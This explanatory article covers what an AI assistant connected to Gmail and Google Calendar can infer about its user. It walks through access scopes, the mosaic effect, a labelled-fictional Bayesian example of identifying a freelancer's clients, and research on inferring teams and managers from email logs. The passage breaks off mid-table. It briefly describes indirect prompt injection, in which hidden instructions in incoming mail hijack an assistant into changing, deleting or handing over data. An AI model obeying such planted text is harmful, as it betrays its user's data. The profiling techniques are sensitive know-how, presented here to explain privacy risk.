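# What a personal AI assistant can infer about its user from email and calendar access

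## What an assistant can read in a mailbox and a calendar

A personal AI assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that answers questions and carries out tasks for one person. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are the best known. At first, an assistant has only the information its user types in. Once the user connects a mail account and a calendar, it can use years of correspondence and appointments to infer things the user never told it, such as what they do for a living, who their clients are and whom they depend on. An inference here means a conclusion about the user that no single message or calendar event states. The inferences an assistant can make depend first on which messages and events it can read.

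### Connecting an account

The user picks a mail service in the assistant's settings, signs in on the mail provider's own page and approves a list of permissions. The assistant never receives the password. Instead, under the OAuth 2.0 standard, the provider issues a token, a string of characters that stands for the approved permissions. A token can expire after about an hour, but Google's *Configure the Gmail MCP server* explains that an application can ask for "offline access" and renew its token without the user signing in again.

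Permissions come in bundles called scopes. Read access lets an assistant search and open messages and calendar events, but not send or change them. Gmail has a read-only scope, and other scopes add drafting, sending and filing. An assistant needs only read access to draw conclusions about its user.

The Gmail read scope covers the whole account, so a user cannot use it to share work correspondence but withhold letters from a hospital. According to Google's *MCP Tools Reference* for Gmail, a search with no terms by default lists every thread, including archived and sent mail, but not spam, trash or drafts. An optional setting adds the trash.

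The company behind an assistant may promise to use less than this. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* says that Claude opens the account only when a request calls for it, and then retrieves the minimum it needs. This restrains idle browsing, but it restrains inference less, because the minimum depends on the question. "When is my flight?" needs one message, while "What should you know about me?" could justify reading many.

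### What the fields contain

For each message in a list of search results, the assistant receives the sender's address, the "To" and "Cc" addresses, the date, the subject, the labels and a snippet of the text. When it opens the thread, it can also get the full body and the name and file type of each attachment. Claude's Gmail connection does not open attachments, but their names are often informative. For example, a file called "Lease renewal, signed" suggests that someone has renewed a lease.

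Replies usually include a copy of the messages they answer, so one email can contain a conversation that ran for months, including exchanges between other people from before anyone copied the user in. Deleting the original message does not delete the copies.

Everything about a message other than its text is metadata, chiefly the sender, recipients and time. Google's search tool has a setting that returns little more than these and omits even the subject line. The tool also returns an estimate of how many threads match a search, which Google advises developers to treat as a lower bound. An assistant can use this estimate to get a rough idea of how much someone corresponds with a given address without reading the text of any message.

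Calendar events are shorter than emails and more tightly structured. Google's *MCP Tools Reference* for Calendar lists a title, a description, a place, start and end times with a time zone, the organizer, and each attendee's name, address and reply. Events can also include attached files and dial-in codes for calls. A recurrence rule records that an event repeats, say, every Tuesday, so an assistant can learn from one field that two people meet weekly instead of piecing it together from several emails. Some entries, such as out-of-office blocks and working locations, describe the user's whereabouts, and working locations can specify the floor and desk. By default the tool returns only events from the next seven days and leaves out working locations and birthdays, but an assistant can request these and past events too.

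### Facts the owner never typed

The owner of a mailbox writes only part of what is in it. The rest comes from colleagues, relatives, shops, banks and airlines, and much of it is automated. A shop's receipt contains a home address and a clothing size, and a dental practice's reminder contains the date of a treatment. In a calendar, whoever organizes a meeting usually chooses its title and description. Google has a separate event type for entries that come from Gmail, so a booking confirmation can become an appointment without anyone typing it in.

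This makes a mailbox different from a conversation with a chatbot, where the user chose each sentence. Someone who is careful never to write about their health may still have an inbox full of messages about it. The assistant can also search for such messages by category, because Gmail sorts mail into categories that include purchases and reservations.

Other people's words are also less reliable as evidence about the user. A marketing email may greet its recipient as a homeowner because somebody bought a bad address list. Google warns developers about a deliberate attack, indirect prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in an incoming message hijack the assistant and make it change, delete or hand over data. Strangers' wrong guesses are probably a more frequent problem for inference, because in a mailbox they look much like facts.

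### From question to answer

Google suggests testing a new connection by asking, "What did Ariel say in her last email about our marketing plan?" The search tool does not accept ordinary language, so the model first converts the question into Gmail's search syntax, perhaps as a search for mail from Ariel's address containing "marketing plan". The tool returns up to 20 matching threads per page by default, and the model can raise that limit to 50. The model picks the latest thread, calls a second tool to fetch the text, and writes a summary. Harder questions take several rounds, with the model using a name from one thread as the next search term.

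The assistant reads only part of the available data in each round. In a mailbox of 40,000 messages, what it can infer about the user depends on which searches it runs and which results it opens. It combines what it reads with general knowledge from its training, such as the fact that a sender's domain belongs to a law firm, or that people who receive a certain tax form are usually self-employed.

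When the assistant looks up Ariel's opinion of the marketing plan, it retrieves something that a message states. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of inference, in which Alice asks a language model to help her write to her manager requesting sick leave. Alice has not described her role at work, her relationship with the manager or her health, but the model can plausibly infer something about all three using general knowledge of how workplaces function and how people write to their superiors.

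Monteiro and colleagues split the process into two steps. The first extracts facts that the text states, and the second derives further claims from those facts. In an illustration of their software, the stated facts are that a user wanted help with a sick-leave note, said she could send a client handoff that night, and had woken up with a fever again. From these, the software infers with 78% confidence that she may feel pressure to work while sick.

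A reader can check the first hop against the source message, but the second is harder to check. Claude's answers cite the emails and events behind them, and the software built by Monteiro and colleagues links each inference to its supporting messages. These links are useful, but they show only where a claim came from. All three of the sick woman's messages could be genuine and she might still feel no pressure. Researchers also disagree about what counts as inference. Monteiro and colleagues point out that some earlier privacy researchers count the extraction of stated facts, so an accuracy figure for inference may mix easy lookups with real deduction.

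Counting blurs the line between reading and inference a little. TechRadar's *I’m loving the new Gmail and Calendar access in ChatGPT Plus* includes the sample question "Who emails me the most?" No single message contains the answer, so it counts as an inference here, though the assistant does little more than count messages. Concluding that the most frequent sender is the user's boss is a further and much riskier inference.

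### Fragments that add up

The mosaic effect means that pieces of information that reveal little on their own can reveal something sensitive when combined. The term comes from US intelligence and national security law. Analysts worried that an adversary could assemble unclassified fragments into a secret, and US courts have often deferred to agencies that withheld harmless-looking records for this reason.

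Suppose a user's calendar has an entry titled "errand" for Thursday at 12:30, with a street address. An automated email confirms visitor parking at the same address, and a former manager writes, "Of course, give them my number." An assistant could infer little from any one of these, but together they suggest that the user is interviewing for a job, which the user may not have told anyone about.

How strong the suggestion is, and how specific, depends on what else the assistant can consult. It helps to keep three levels of evidence apart:

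1. **Mail and calendar alone.** The assistant has the messages, the events and the general knowledge in its model. It can suspect an interview but may have no idea with whom.
2. **Mail and calendar plus web enrichment,** which means adding facts from online searches. The assistant looks up the address, finds the head office of a competitor, and sees that the competitor is advertising a post in the user's field.
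3. **Mail, calendar and web plus photos, search history or other accounts.** The user searched for typical salaries at that company on Wednesday night.

In this case, the assistant formed its suspicion from the mailbox and found the employer's name through a web search. People who are startled by what an assistant knows tend to assume that all of it came from the mailbox. Switching off web search would remove the name but leave the suspicion. Better evidence can also make an assistant more confident in a wrong conclusion. For example, the user may have gone to that office to see a friend, and looked up the salaries on the friend's behalf.

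The mosaic effect explains how someone can infer a sensitive fact from mundane ones, but not whether anyone has been wronged. Much of the research on privacy and AI addresses that question with contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy is kept when information flows according to the norms of the setting it came from. Monteiro and colleagues list the relevant factors as the type of information, the social context, the recipient and the principle that governs the transfer. A patient who tells a doctor about an illness expects the doctor to share it with a specialist but not with an employer.

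On this view, knowing that a fact was "already in the inbox" does little to settle whether an assistant may use it. An assistant that keeps Thursday lunchtime free because it suspects an interview is arguably doing what its user wants. If the same suspicion influences a message it drafts to the user's current manager, the assistant has used the information where it should not. Inferred facts are somewhat hard for the theory to handle, because nobody sent them in any setting. A parking firm, a former manager and the user each supplied part of the evidence for the interview, and it is not obvious whose norms should govern the combined inference.

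### Which assistants connect, and what Google changed

By the end of 2026, all three of the best-known assistants could read mail and calendars. Claude connects to Gmail and Google Calendar for every user, including those on free accounts. An earlier Anthropic help page, *Using the Gmail and Google Calendar Integrations*, described access as read-only and limited to paying customers. Android Authority's *Claude can now do almost anything you want in Gmail* (2026) reported that Claude gained the ability to send email in August. ChatGPT connects to the same two Google services and, according to OpenAI's *Outlook Email and Calendar apps in ChatGPT*, to Microsoft's equivalents. Gemini had access to Gmail before ChatGPT did, and Google has since added Personal Intelligence, which also draws on other Google data. Smaller products read mail and calendars too, including Town, which profiles a new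 user within 90 seconds.

Notebookcheck reports that since 28 August 2026, ChatGPT subscribers on most paid plans have been able to connect several Google accounts and use them in one conversation, so ChatGPT can draw on both a work mailbox and a private one for the same answer. OpenAI says that if the user has switched on Memory, which carries information from one chat to the next, eligible material from connected Google apps may help personalize ChatGPT. Information it finds while answering one question may then affect its answers to others.

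In November 2026 Google changed how outside assistants reach Gmail. Many had been using the same programming interfaces as ordinary apps. On 24 November Google opened a set of its own servers to all developers (Google, *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control*, 2026). The servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI applications call outside tools. Under new terms that take effect on 1 February 2027, any tool that an AI agent drives must go through Google's servers, and Google may cut off one that does not (Smith, *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Own Servers to Reach Gmail*, adds that agents may also use Google's command-line tool, and that those that keep using the old interfaces will get the lowest usage allowance whatever plan they pay for. According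 to The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data*, business customers and developers objected that the change could make agents more complicated to build.

The change affects reading less than the complaints might suggest. The new Gmail server still lets an assistant search the account and open whole threads. Google has built in logs, administrator controls and prompts that ask the user to approve sensitive steps. Its examples of sensitive steps are sending mail, altering shared events, changing or trashing files and opening shared data. They don't include searching one's own mail, so an assistant could reach a conclusion about its user without triggering a prompt.

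The storage rules go further. By Smith's account, developers may process the data only for tasks the user has authorized, must delete it when the user disconnects, and may not train models on it. Google can also impose a 30-day limit on keeping anything in a category that includes memory indexes and user profiles (the claims about a user that an assistant records for later). Smith expects that an assistant with a long-term index of someone's inbox would have to rebuild it every month or give it up. That would inconvenience developers and give users some protection, mostly against old profiles left in forgotten databases. It would do less to prevent the inferences themselves, since an assistant that still has read access can reread the same messages and reach the same conclusions.

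## A worked example: finding a freelancer's clients

Suppose a freelance web designer called Ines connects her Gmail account and calendar to an assistant and asks, "Who are my clients?" Ines and all the figures about her mailbox are made up. She has never written down a list of clients, so the assistant has to infer the answer from signals, which are pieces of evidence in messages and events, such as a sender's domain or a recurring meeting. A real assistant would probably work in a messier order and almost certainly wouldn't write out the arithmetic, but working through the steps by hand makes it easier to see how much confidence the evidence supports.

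### Sorting the senders

The assistant first groups Ines's 12,000 messages by domain, the part of the sender's address after the @ sign. This produces a few hundred groups. The director, the education officer and the bookkeeper of the Wexley Museum (also fictional) all write from the museum's domain, so their messages end up in one group.

Domains identify organizations only roughly. A bakery owner who writes from a personal Gmail address has the same domain as Ines's cousin, so for the big free mail services the assistant has to use full addresses and signatures instead.

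Next, the assistant discards newsletters and mail from shops. It can spot these by their unsubscribe links, no-reply addresses and Gmail's category for purchases. The best clue is probably that Ines has never replied to the sender, since few people have clients they have never answered. The assistant should discard individual messages rather than whole domains, because the museum may send Ines its newsletter as well as its instructions. It should also keep automated mail from project tools, which looks like junk but contains some of the best evidence in the mailbox.

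This leaves 40 outside organizations that Ines deals with repeatedly. They include her clients, but also her accountant, her dentist, a web hosting company and her son's school.

Commercial software already does a version of this. HoneyBook's *Use Gmail lead finder to capture leads and create projects* describes a tool that searches Gmail for possible clients of freelancers and small businesses. The tool is on by default once the user connects an account. It scans the past 30 days of mail and then monitors new messages for inquiries. It recognizes inquiries from wedding marketplaces, such as The Knot and WeddingWire, by the sender's domain. It creates nothing if the sender's address is too generic to identify a person. The prospects never learn that the software has identified them. This task is narrower than the one Ines has set, because the tool looks only for new prospects and skips people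 who already have a booked project.

An email's domain can identify the service that delivered the message rather than the client who wrote it. Tabatha (2026), a HoneyBook user, complained in *Disappointed with elimination of Chrome extension* that the lead finder recorded inquiries from wedding directories as email leads and left out the directory's name. HoneyBook's support team replied that the system could not check how an inquiry had originated. Many marketplaces also pass messages through a relay address, and HoneyBook warns users to replace it with the client's real one.

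### Reading the work

The assistant now looks for signs that Ines is doing web design for any of the 40 organizations. It starts with the automated mail it kept. Basecamp and Jira are used to track tasks, and Figma is used to design web pages. All three send emails when a colleague comments or assigns a job. One message in Ines's inbox reports a new comment in a project called "Wexley Museum relaunch". It came from the tool's domain, so the assistant would have missed the connection to the museum if it had looked only at the sender's domain.

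Software can easily read project names like this because they appear in a predictable form. Basecamp's *New*, a post written before Google discontinued its Inbox app, announced that Inbox would group Basecamp's notifications by project or team. According to Atlassian's *Available external user security policy settings*, emails from the company's products also contain a preview of the content, such as a Jira issue. An issue title like "Fix donation button on mobile" describes well what someone has hired a web designer to do.

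The assistant then searches for draft website text. The museum's education officer has written, "Here's the new wording for the Visit Us page," followed by opening hours and directions to the car park. The assistant matches the text to the museum by the name in it and the sender's domain. Organizations rarely send draft text to people who aren't involved in their website, so Ines is probably working on the museum's. However, the organization that the text describes may not be the one that hired her. A design agency working for the museum could forward the text to Ines, in which case her client is the agency. The assistant could also miss the text if it arrived in an attachment that the assistant can't open.

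The assistant then checks the calendar for recurring meetings and looks at the attendees' email domains. Ines has a call with three people from the museum every second Tuesday. A recurring meeting is weaker evidence that someone is a client, because she also meets regularly with her accountant and has breakfast with other designers every month.

Finally, the assistant writes, "The Wexley Museum is probably a client. You seem to be rebuilding its website." Ideally it would attach the notification, the draft text and the calendar event so Ines could check them.

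Khan, He and colleagues (2026) built *GraphProfiler*, software that attaches evidence in this way. They tested it on synthetic posts and on posts from pseudonymous Reddit users, rather than on mail. GraphProfiler saves each post as a separate file. A language model extracts facts and connections from the files, such as "part-time work" or "budgets for essentials", each with a link to the post it came from. These form a graph of the person's life. To infer someone's income, for example, the software retrieves the relevant part of the graph, and the model makes a guess and cites the entries that support it. The software then follows those entries back to the original posts. The model never types the name of a source post, so it can't invent one.

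In one GraphProfiler example, a synthetic user writes three posts that joke about counting every yuan spent on essentials, mention juggling a job and college, and say that hobbies need money that "doesn't grow on trees". No post states an income, but GraphProfiler infers that it is low and cites those posts as evidence. The museum claim is inferred in much the same way, from a project notification, some draft text and a calendar event.

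GraphProfiler was right 86.7% of the time on the synthetic collection, which covered eight attributes including occupation and income. On Reddit, where the test covered only age and sex, it was right 84.6% of the time. Giving the model a user's whole history worked better on both, with 88.7% and 92.1%, though it failed for seven Reddit users whose histories were too long. So the links reduced accuracy somewhat, at least in this design.

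Two annotators who didn't know which posts the software had cited judged that the cited posts supported the conclusion in 85% of their ratings. But they said the same of 33% of randomly chosen posts by the same person. Because random posts can also look like support, Ines shouldn't be too reassured when the evidence under a claim looks reasonable.

HoneyBook's claims have become more ambitious. In *Gmail Lead Finder Notifications?*, Underbakke (2025) wished that the tool would create a project from the body of an email. A reply on the company's forum explained that the tool collected only contact details and a short summary. HoneyBook later described a version that searched the previous three months of email and added leads to the user's contacts page. The current version searches only the last 30 days, but it also creates a project for each qualifying inquiry. It fills in the type of work,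 date and place if it can find them, and creates the project even if some are missing. Inferences that used to appear in a note about a contact now appear in the user's list of projects, alongside projects the user entered by hand.

### Putting a number on it

Suppose 6 of Ines's 40 organizations are clients. Before looking at any signals, the assistant should therefore put the odds that the museum is a client at 6:34, a probability of 15%.

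Each signal then multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the signal is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose freelance designers have recurring meetings with 75% of their clients and 15% of the other organizations they deal with. A recurring meeting then has a likelihood ratio of 75/15, or 5. It raises the odds to 30:34, a probability of 30/(30 + 34), or 47%.

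The figure is this low because Ines has far more non-clients than clients, even though regular meetings are five times as common among clients. At these rates, she would have regular meetings with four or five of her 6 clients and about five of the other 34 organizations, so a regular meeting picked at random would be slightly less likely than not to be with a client.

Let a project notification have a likelihood ratio of 12 and draft website text a ratio of 20. If the assistant multiplies all three together, it gets:

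| Evidence added | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 6:34 | 15% |
| Recurring meeting | 5 | 30:34 | 47% |
| Project notification | 12 | 360:34 | 91% |
| Draft website text | 20 | 7,200:34 | 99.5% |

Through the mosaic effect, the assistant seems to have inferred with near certainty that the museum is a client, even though no single message in the mailbox states this.

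This calculation has two problems. The first is that the assistant doesn't know the starting odds. They depend on how many clients Ines has, which is part of what she asked it to find out, so it would have to guess from general knowledge of how freelancers work. Given the meeting and the notification, the probability is 91% if she has 6 clients, but 76% if she has 2 and 96% if she has 12.

The other problem is more serious.

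### When signals share a cause

The assistant can multiply likelihood ratios this way only if the signals are independent once we know whether the museum is a client. The notification and the draft text aren't independent, because both exist as a result of Ines working on the museum's website. Once someone sets up a project for a new website, somebody will eventually send text for it, whether or not anyone is paying the designer.

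Suppose, for example, that 60% of clients generate project notifications, against 5% of other organizations, which gives the ratio of 12. Suppose also that 60% of clients send draft text, against 3% of others, which gives the ratio of 20. Among the organizations that generate notifications, 90% of clients also send draft text, but so do 60% of non-clients, because they have a website project too. Once the assistant has accounted for the notifications, the draft text has a likelihood ratio of only 90/60, or 1.5.

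The odds are then 540:34, so the probability is 94% instead of 99.5%. The chance that the claim is wrong rises from about 1 in 213 to about 1 in 17.

Even 94% is probably too high. The call every second Tuesday is presumably about the website as well, so it shares a cause with the other two signals. If the call added no evidence once the assistant knew about the project, the probability would be 76%. The right figure is probably between 76% and 94%, depending on how often people hold regular calls about unpaid website projects.

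Language models do make this mistake, though the best ones can avoid it when given enough information. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gave models six reports about a yes-or-no question, three from each of two sources. Each report was right 65% of the time. The paper also gave the models the exact strength of the link between reports from the same source, so there was a correct answer to compare with theirs. With a moderate link (a correlation of 0.3), a second agreeing report from the same source counts for about half as much as an independent report, and a third report counts for about a sixth as much. With a complete link, extra reports add nothing.

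Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the correct probability nearly every time. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, overcounted. When the link was complete, it counted three agreeing reports as 2.9 instead of one. GPT-6 Luna undercounted and mostly stayed close to the starting odds.

One remedy is to tell the model to count each source once. This helped Haiku when the reports from one source were strongly linked. But when the reports were independent, Opus and Sol followed the instruction perfectly and gave worse answers, because this meant discarding good evidence. For Ines's assistant, the equivalent would be to ignore the draft text completely. With a true ratio of 1.5, this would lose little evidence, but in other cases it could lose a lot.

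Working from a mailbox is also harder than this test, because nothing in the mail states how strongly two signals are linked. When Shao and colleagues described the link in words and withheld the numbers, Opus matched the exact answer in only 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435. Both had matched it in all 998 when given the numbers. Some of this drop was unavoidable, since the exact answer depends on the missing numbers. But an assistant reading Ines's mail has even less information than the models had.

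An assistant may recognize that two signals come from the same project and still count them as independent evidence. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested models on medical papers, where a single clinical trial often produces several publications. They asked GPT-5.5 which of two later papers came from a new trial, and it answered correctly ten times out of ten for each of three medical topics. In separate sessions, they asked it to combine a trial's original report with a later paper on the same trial, and it counted the later paper as independent support five times out of five for each topic. The model could recognize a shared origin when asked, but it didn't use that ability when it weighed the evidence.

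Krishna and colleagues addressed this error by labeling each paper with its trial and telling the model to combine evidence trial by trial. On two further topics, this cut GPT-5.5's error rate from four in five attempts to none, and the model still gave credit to trials that were independent. Results for other models were mixed. An assistant could do the same with mail by sorting signals into projects, then judging how much evidence each project as a whole provides about whether someone is a client.

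Quoted replies cause a cruder version of the problem. If the education officer's draft text appears in five replies, the assistant may find it five times. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) gave language models false claims about invented people, either in one news report or in three identical reprints from different outlets. With three copies instead of one, the share of claims accepted rose from 6% to 71% for Llama 3.2 and from 21% to 90% for phi4, both small models. A note explaining that all the copies came from one wire story made no significant difference to either model. The more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% of the claims after three copies without the note and none with it.

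None of these researchers used email. Five replies in a thread look less like separate sources than news reports from different outlets do. Metales and colleagues found that when the three copies came from a single outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims, but phi4 still accepted 62%. So copies within one thread may do less harm than copies from several people at the museum.

### What narrower access would change

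If Ines gave the assistant less access, it would lose some signals and keep others. For example, Gmail has a permission that Google describes as allowing a view of labels and headers but not the body of an email. The subject line is one of the headers, so the assistant would still see a notification that names the project in its subject, but not the draft text. The table shows what the assistant could conclude with different kinds of access, if we treat the meeting as separate evidence and correct for the overlap between the notification and the text.

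| What the assistant can read | Signals it finds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Meeting | 47% |
| Email headers | Notification | 68% |
| Full emails | Notification, draft text | 76% |
| Calendar and email headers | Meeting, notification | 91% |
| Calendar and full emails | All three | 94% |

Hiding the text of every email lowers the probability by only three points if the assistant can still see the headers and the calendar. The draft website text is the strongest signal on its own, but most of what it could add is already available from the notification. Removing the meeting lowers the probability by 18 points, even though it is the weakest of the three signals, because nothing else in this table duplicates it.

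Clients can weaken some signals too. Atlassian's *Control email content and notifications* explains how an organization's administrator can block content previews in emails to external users, which would include a freelancer like Ines. If the museum did this, and the assistant could no longer tell which project the notification was about, it would still have the meeting and the draft text. Those two signals give a 95% probability that the museum is a client, one point higher than all three together. At the invented rates, every non-client that sends draft text also generates notifications, but only 90% of clients that send draft text do, so the notification counts very slightly against the museum being a client. The one-point difference doesn't matter in practice. The notification and the draft text provide nearly the same evidence, so the assistant needs only one of them.

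Khan and colleagues found the same kind of redundancy in real posts. They took 30 Reddit users whose age or sex GraphProfiler had inferred correctly, deleted the posts it had cited, rebuilt the graph and asked again. GraphProfiler was still right 73.3% of the time, compared with 88.3% when they deleted the same number of random posts. The cited posts mattered, but most of the conclusions survived without them because other posts contained similar clues. In the synthetic collection, the corresponding figures were 66.4% and 80.9%. For the user who counted every yuan, deleting the cited posts changed the inferred income from low to medium, which was less accurate.

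Deleting the few emails that seem to give a fact away may not hide it. GraphProfiler typically cited only about 3% of a Reddit user's posts, but the other 97% could still contain evidence for the same conclusions. Ines would have to delete the cited messages, ask again, delete whatever the assistant cited next, and perhaps repeat this several times before it stopped reaching the same conclusion.

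Failing to find a signal is different from being unable to look for it. An assistant that can see only the calendar should stay at 47%, because it doesn't know whether the mail contains notifications or draft text. If an assistant with full access searches the mail thoroughly and finds neither, the probability that the museum is a client falls to 24%, because at the invented rates 34% of clients produce neither signal, compared with 95% of non-clients. Fuller access can therefore make an assistant less inclined to jump to a conclusion, but only if it treats an empty search as evidence instead of just moving on to the next search.

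### What the evidence cannot settle

Suppose Ines's sister runs the museum, and Ines is rebuilding its website for free. The project would generate the same notifications, the education officer would send the same text about the car park, and the call would still take place every second Tuesday. This is all good evidence that Ines works on the museum's website, but it does little to show whether the museum pays her.

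Unpaid work probably accounts for most of the remaining chance of error. Dentists and schools don't usually send people draft copy, so the few non-clients that send it to Ines are mostly organizations she helps for free. Suppose she has 6 paying clients and 2 unpaid projects, and that both kinds produce the same signals. Once the assistant is sure that she is building the museum's website, the odds that the museum is a paying client are 6 to 2, a probability of 75%. Fifty more notifications wouldn't change those odds, because an unpaid project would be just as likely to produce each one. If the assistant kept multiplying the odds by 12, it would become more certain without any new evidence that the museum pays her.

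An invoice would be strong evidence that the museum is a paying client. Suppose Ines's sent mail contains an attachment called "Invoice 0147 Wexley Museum". If an invoice is 100 times as likely with a paying client as with anyone else, it raises the probability from 76%, the cautious estimate, to 99.7%. It raises it this much because it concerns payment, which the other signals hardly touch. To confirm that the museum actually paid, the assistant would still need something like a payment notice from Ines's bank.

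Many freelancers send invoices through separate software, so a missing invoice in Ines's mail is only weak evidence that she works for free. OpenAI lists a HoneyBook plugin that lets ChatGPT look up a user's clients, active projects and unpaid invoices. If Ines used HoneyBook and connected it, the assistant could answer her question directly, but it would mostly be looking up a fact recorded outside her mail and calendar rather than inferring it from them.

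A web search would be less useful here. It might find a design credit for Ines at the bottom of the museum's home page, which would confirm that she built the site but not that she was paid. HoneyBook treats this sort of information separately from what it finds in Gmail. It can automatically add further contact details and social media links to new contacts, but not to those imported from Gmail.

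The assistant may also have trouble telling whether a client is current. If the last draft text arrived in March and the calls stopped in April, the museum may be a former client. Or the website may be finished and the museum may still be paying Ines a monthly fee to maintain it, which would produce very few emails. A more honest claim would be, "You worked on the Wexley Museum's website until at least March. I can't tell whether this was paid." This is less impressive than a list of clients, but Ines could correct it quickly.

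### From one claim to a whole profile

Ines asked about her clients, but an assistant writing a profile of her would make many claims. Suppose it makes ten, about her clients, her accountant, her son's school and so on, and each has a 91% chance of being right. If the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.91¹⁰, or about 39%. On average, about one of the ten would be wrong. Ines would probably spot the error, but someone else reading the profile would not know which claim was wrong.

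Overconfidence about single claims compounds when the assistant combines them into a list. If it gave each of ten claims a 99.5% chance of being right, it would give the whole list a 95% chance. If the true chance for each claim were 94%, the whole list would have only a 54% chance of being right.

The same calculation applies to software that records its conclusions automatically. HoneyBook's lead finder can create up to 50 projects per user per day. If 91% of those projects came from real inquiries (another invented figure, not a measurement of HoneyBook), a user who reached the limit would get four or five mistaken projects that day.

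The claims in a profile are seldom independent. If the assistant wrongly assumes that everyone who sends Ines website text is paying her, it will be wrong about both the museum and the food bank whose site she maintains for free. When errors occur together like this, the chance that the whole list is right is higher than 39%, but a list with one mistake is more likely to have several. So if Ines corrects the claim about the museum, the assistant should reconsider the food bank too.

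HoneyBook's correction is more limited. A user can remove a mistaken lead by deleting its project and choosing a reason, such as "Irrelevant lead". HoneyBook uses these reasons to improve accuracy over time, but the immediate effect is only to stop the lead finder from creating new leads from that sender for 60 days.

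## What email logs reveal without the text

With only Ines's calendar and email headers, the assistant could put the probability that the museum was her client at 91%, but much of that confidence came from a subject line that named the project. Without subject lines, an email log shows only who wrote to whom and when. Researchers have studied such logs for more than twenty years and used them to identify teams, managers and work schedules.

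A single entry in an email log can reveal a secret. *Privacy and Data Protection by Design* (2015) gives the example of a journalist who is in touch with someone at a government department. Anyone who learns of the contact may guess that the person at the department is a source, even without reading the messages.

Timestamps can reveal habits. Sims, Sinitsyn and Eidenbenz (2014), in *Hierarchical and Matrix Structures in a Large Organizational Email Network*, found that email traffic at Los Alamos National Laboratory fell on Fridays. Most employees worked longer hours from Monday to Thursday in exchange for every other Friday off, so only slightly more than half the staff were at work on a given Friday. This schedule would probably be even easier to see in one employee's mailbox, where sent mail would stop every second Friday.

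### Finding the teams at HP Labs

In *Email as Spectroscopy* (2003), Tyler, Wilkinson and Huberman tried to find the working groups at their own employer, HP Labs, from the mail server's log. They started with 878,765 emails from about twelve weeks and used only the sender and recipient of each. They discarded mail to or from outsiders, and messages to more than ten people, which were often lab-wide announcements. This left 185,773 emails among 485 employees.

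They then drew a network of people, linking two if they had exchanged at least 30 emails, with at least five in each direction. The network contained 367 people and 1,110 links. Six small groups had no links to anyone else, so the researchers could treat each as a community. The other 343 people formed one connected group, which was harder to divide into communities.

The researchers divided the network using a measure called betweenness. For every pair of people, a program finds the shortest chain of links between them. The betweenness of a link is the number of these chains that pass through it. Links between groups score highly because there are few of them, and every chain from one group to another has to use one. In one of the paper's examples, a single link joins a group of four people to a group of nine. All the chains between the two groups use it, so its betweenness is 4 × 9, or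 36, which is higher than that of any link inside the groups.

The program removes the link with the highest betweenness, recalculates the scores and repeats. Without a stopping rule, it would continue until no links were left. Suppose someone in a network of N people has only one link. That link carries the chains from this person to everyone else, so its betweenness is N − 1, and cutting it would split off one person rather than a second group. The program therefore stops dividing a piece of the network when no link in it scores above N − 1. In the example, N is 13 and the link's score of 36 is above 12, so the program cuts it. The program doesn't divide pieces with fewer than six people, because they are too small to contain two groups.

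The program could place someone who works with two groups in either one, depending on which link it cuts first. Tyler and colleagues therefore added some randomness and divided the network 50 times. In one community, five people appeared all 50 times, while three others appeared 29, 15 and 7 times. These counts roughly indicate how firmly each person belongs. The whole process took about two hours on a desktop computer.

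The program found 66 communities, with an average of 8.4 members. According to the company directory, 49 of them fell entirely within one lab or organizational unit. The other 17 crossed these boundaries, but at least one was a real team, made up of three people from different labs who were working on a circuit board for a printer.

The researchers interviewed 16 people from seven of the communities, and all 16 said that their community reflected reality. Eleven recognized it as their department, four as a project and one as a discussion group. The program had even placed an intern with the right team. But seven said that someone was missing, and six said that one person didn't belong. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because most people could probably make sense of a list of colleagues they email often. Khan and colleagues compared GraphProfiler's cited posts with random ones,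 but the HP interviews had no such comparison.

Sims and colleagues found a similar pattern at Los Alamos, where an algorithm of the same kind divided one research group into two communities. These generally matched two older groups that the laboratory had recently merged. After the merger, people still mostly wrote to their old colleagues.

### Picking out the managers

Tyler and colleagues also found signs of people's rank in the network. They drew it with a standard layout program, which had no information about anyone's job. In this kind of layout, the points repel one another and the links pull like springs. They then calculated the average number of levels between people and the lab director at different distances from the center of the drawing.

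| Distance from center (drawing is 1 unit wide) | Average levels below the director | People |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 | 2.05 | 23 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 3.43 | 71 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 3.88 | 91 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 4.01 | 83 |
| Over 0.4 | 3.66 | 51 |

Senior people tended to be in the middle of the drawing, but this pattern comes mostly from the 23 people nearest the center. Beyond them, average rank varies by little more than half a level, and people at the outer edge rank slightly higher than those just inside it. The drawing could help an outsider find the lab's leaders, but it wouldn't reliably show which of two ordinary employees was more senior.

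In *Combining Machine Learning and Social Network Analysis to Reveal the Organizational Structures*, Nurek and Michalski (2020) tried to predict each person's level in the company hierarchy from nine months of email records at a Polish manufacturer. The records included senders, recipients, dates and times. Of the 154 office staff, 12 were top-level managers, 8 were second-level managers and 134 were regular employees.

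The researchers calculated 16 features for each person. Some described the person's place in the network, such as how many people wrote to them and how often their contacts wrote to one another. Others described behavior, such as how much their contacts changed from month to month, and how often they sent email at weekends or between 4 p.m. and 6 a.m. The researchers then trained four standard types of classifier on employees whose level they knew, and tested the classifiers on the rest.

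Plain accuracy would be misleading here because a program that called everyone a regular employee would be right 87% of the time without finding any managers. Nurek and Michalski instead used the macro F1 score, which has a maximum of 1. For each level, F1 combines the share of the program's picks that are correct with the share of that level's members that it finds. The macro score is the average across levels, so the 20 managers count as much as the 134 regular employees. The program that never finds a manager would score about 0.47.

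The researchers repeated the test on 130 people at Enron, the American energy company whose emails became public during a fraud investigation.

| Company | Task | Random labels | Best classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
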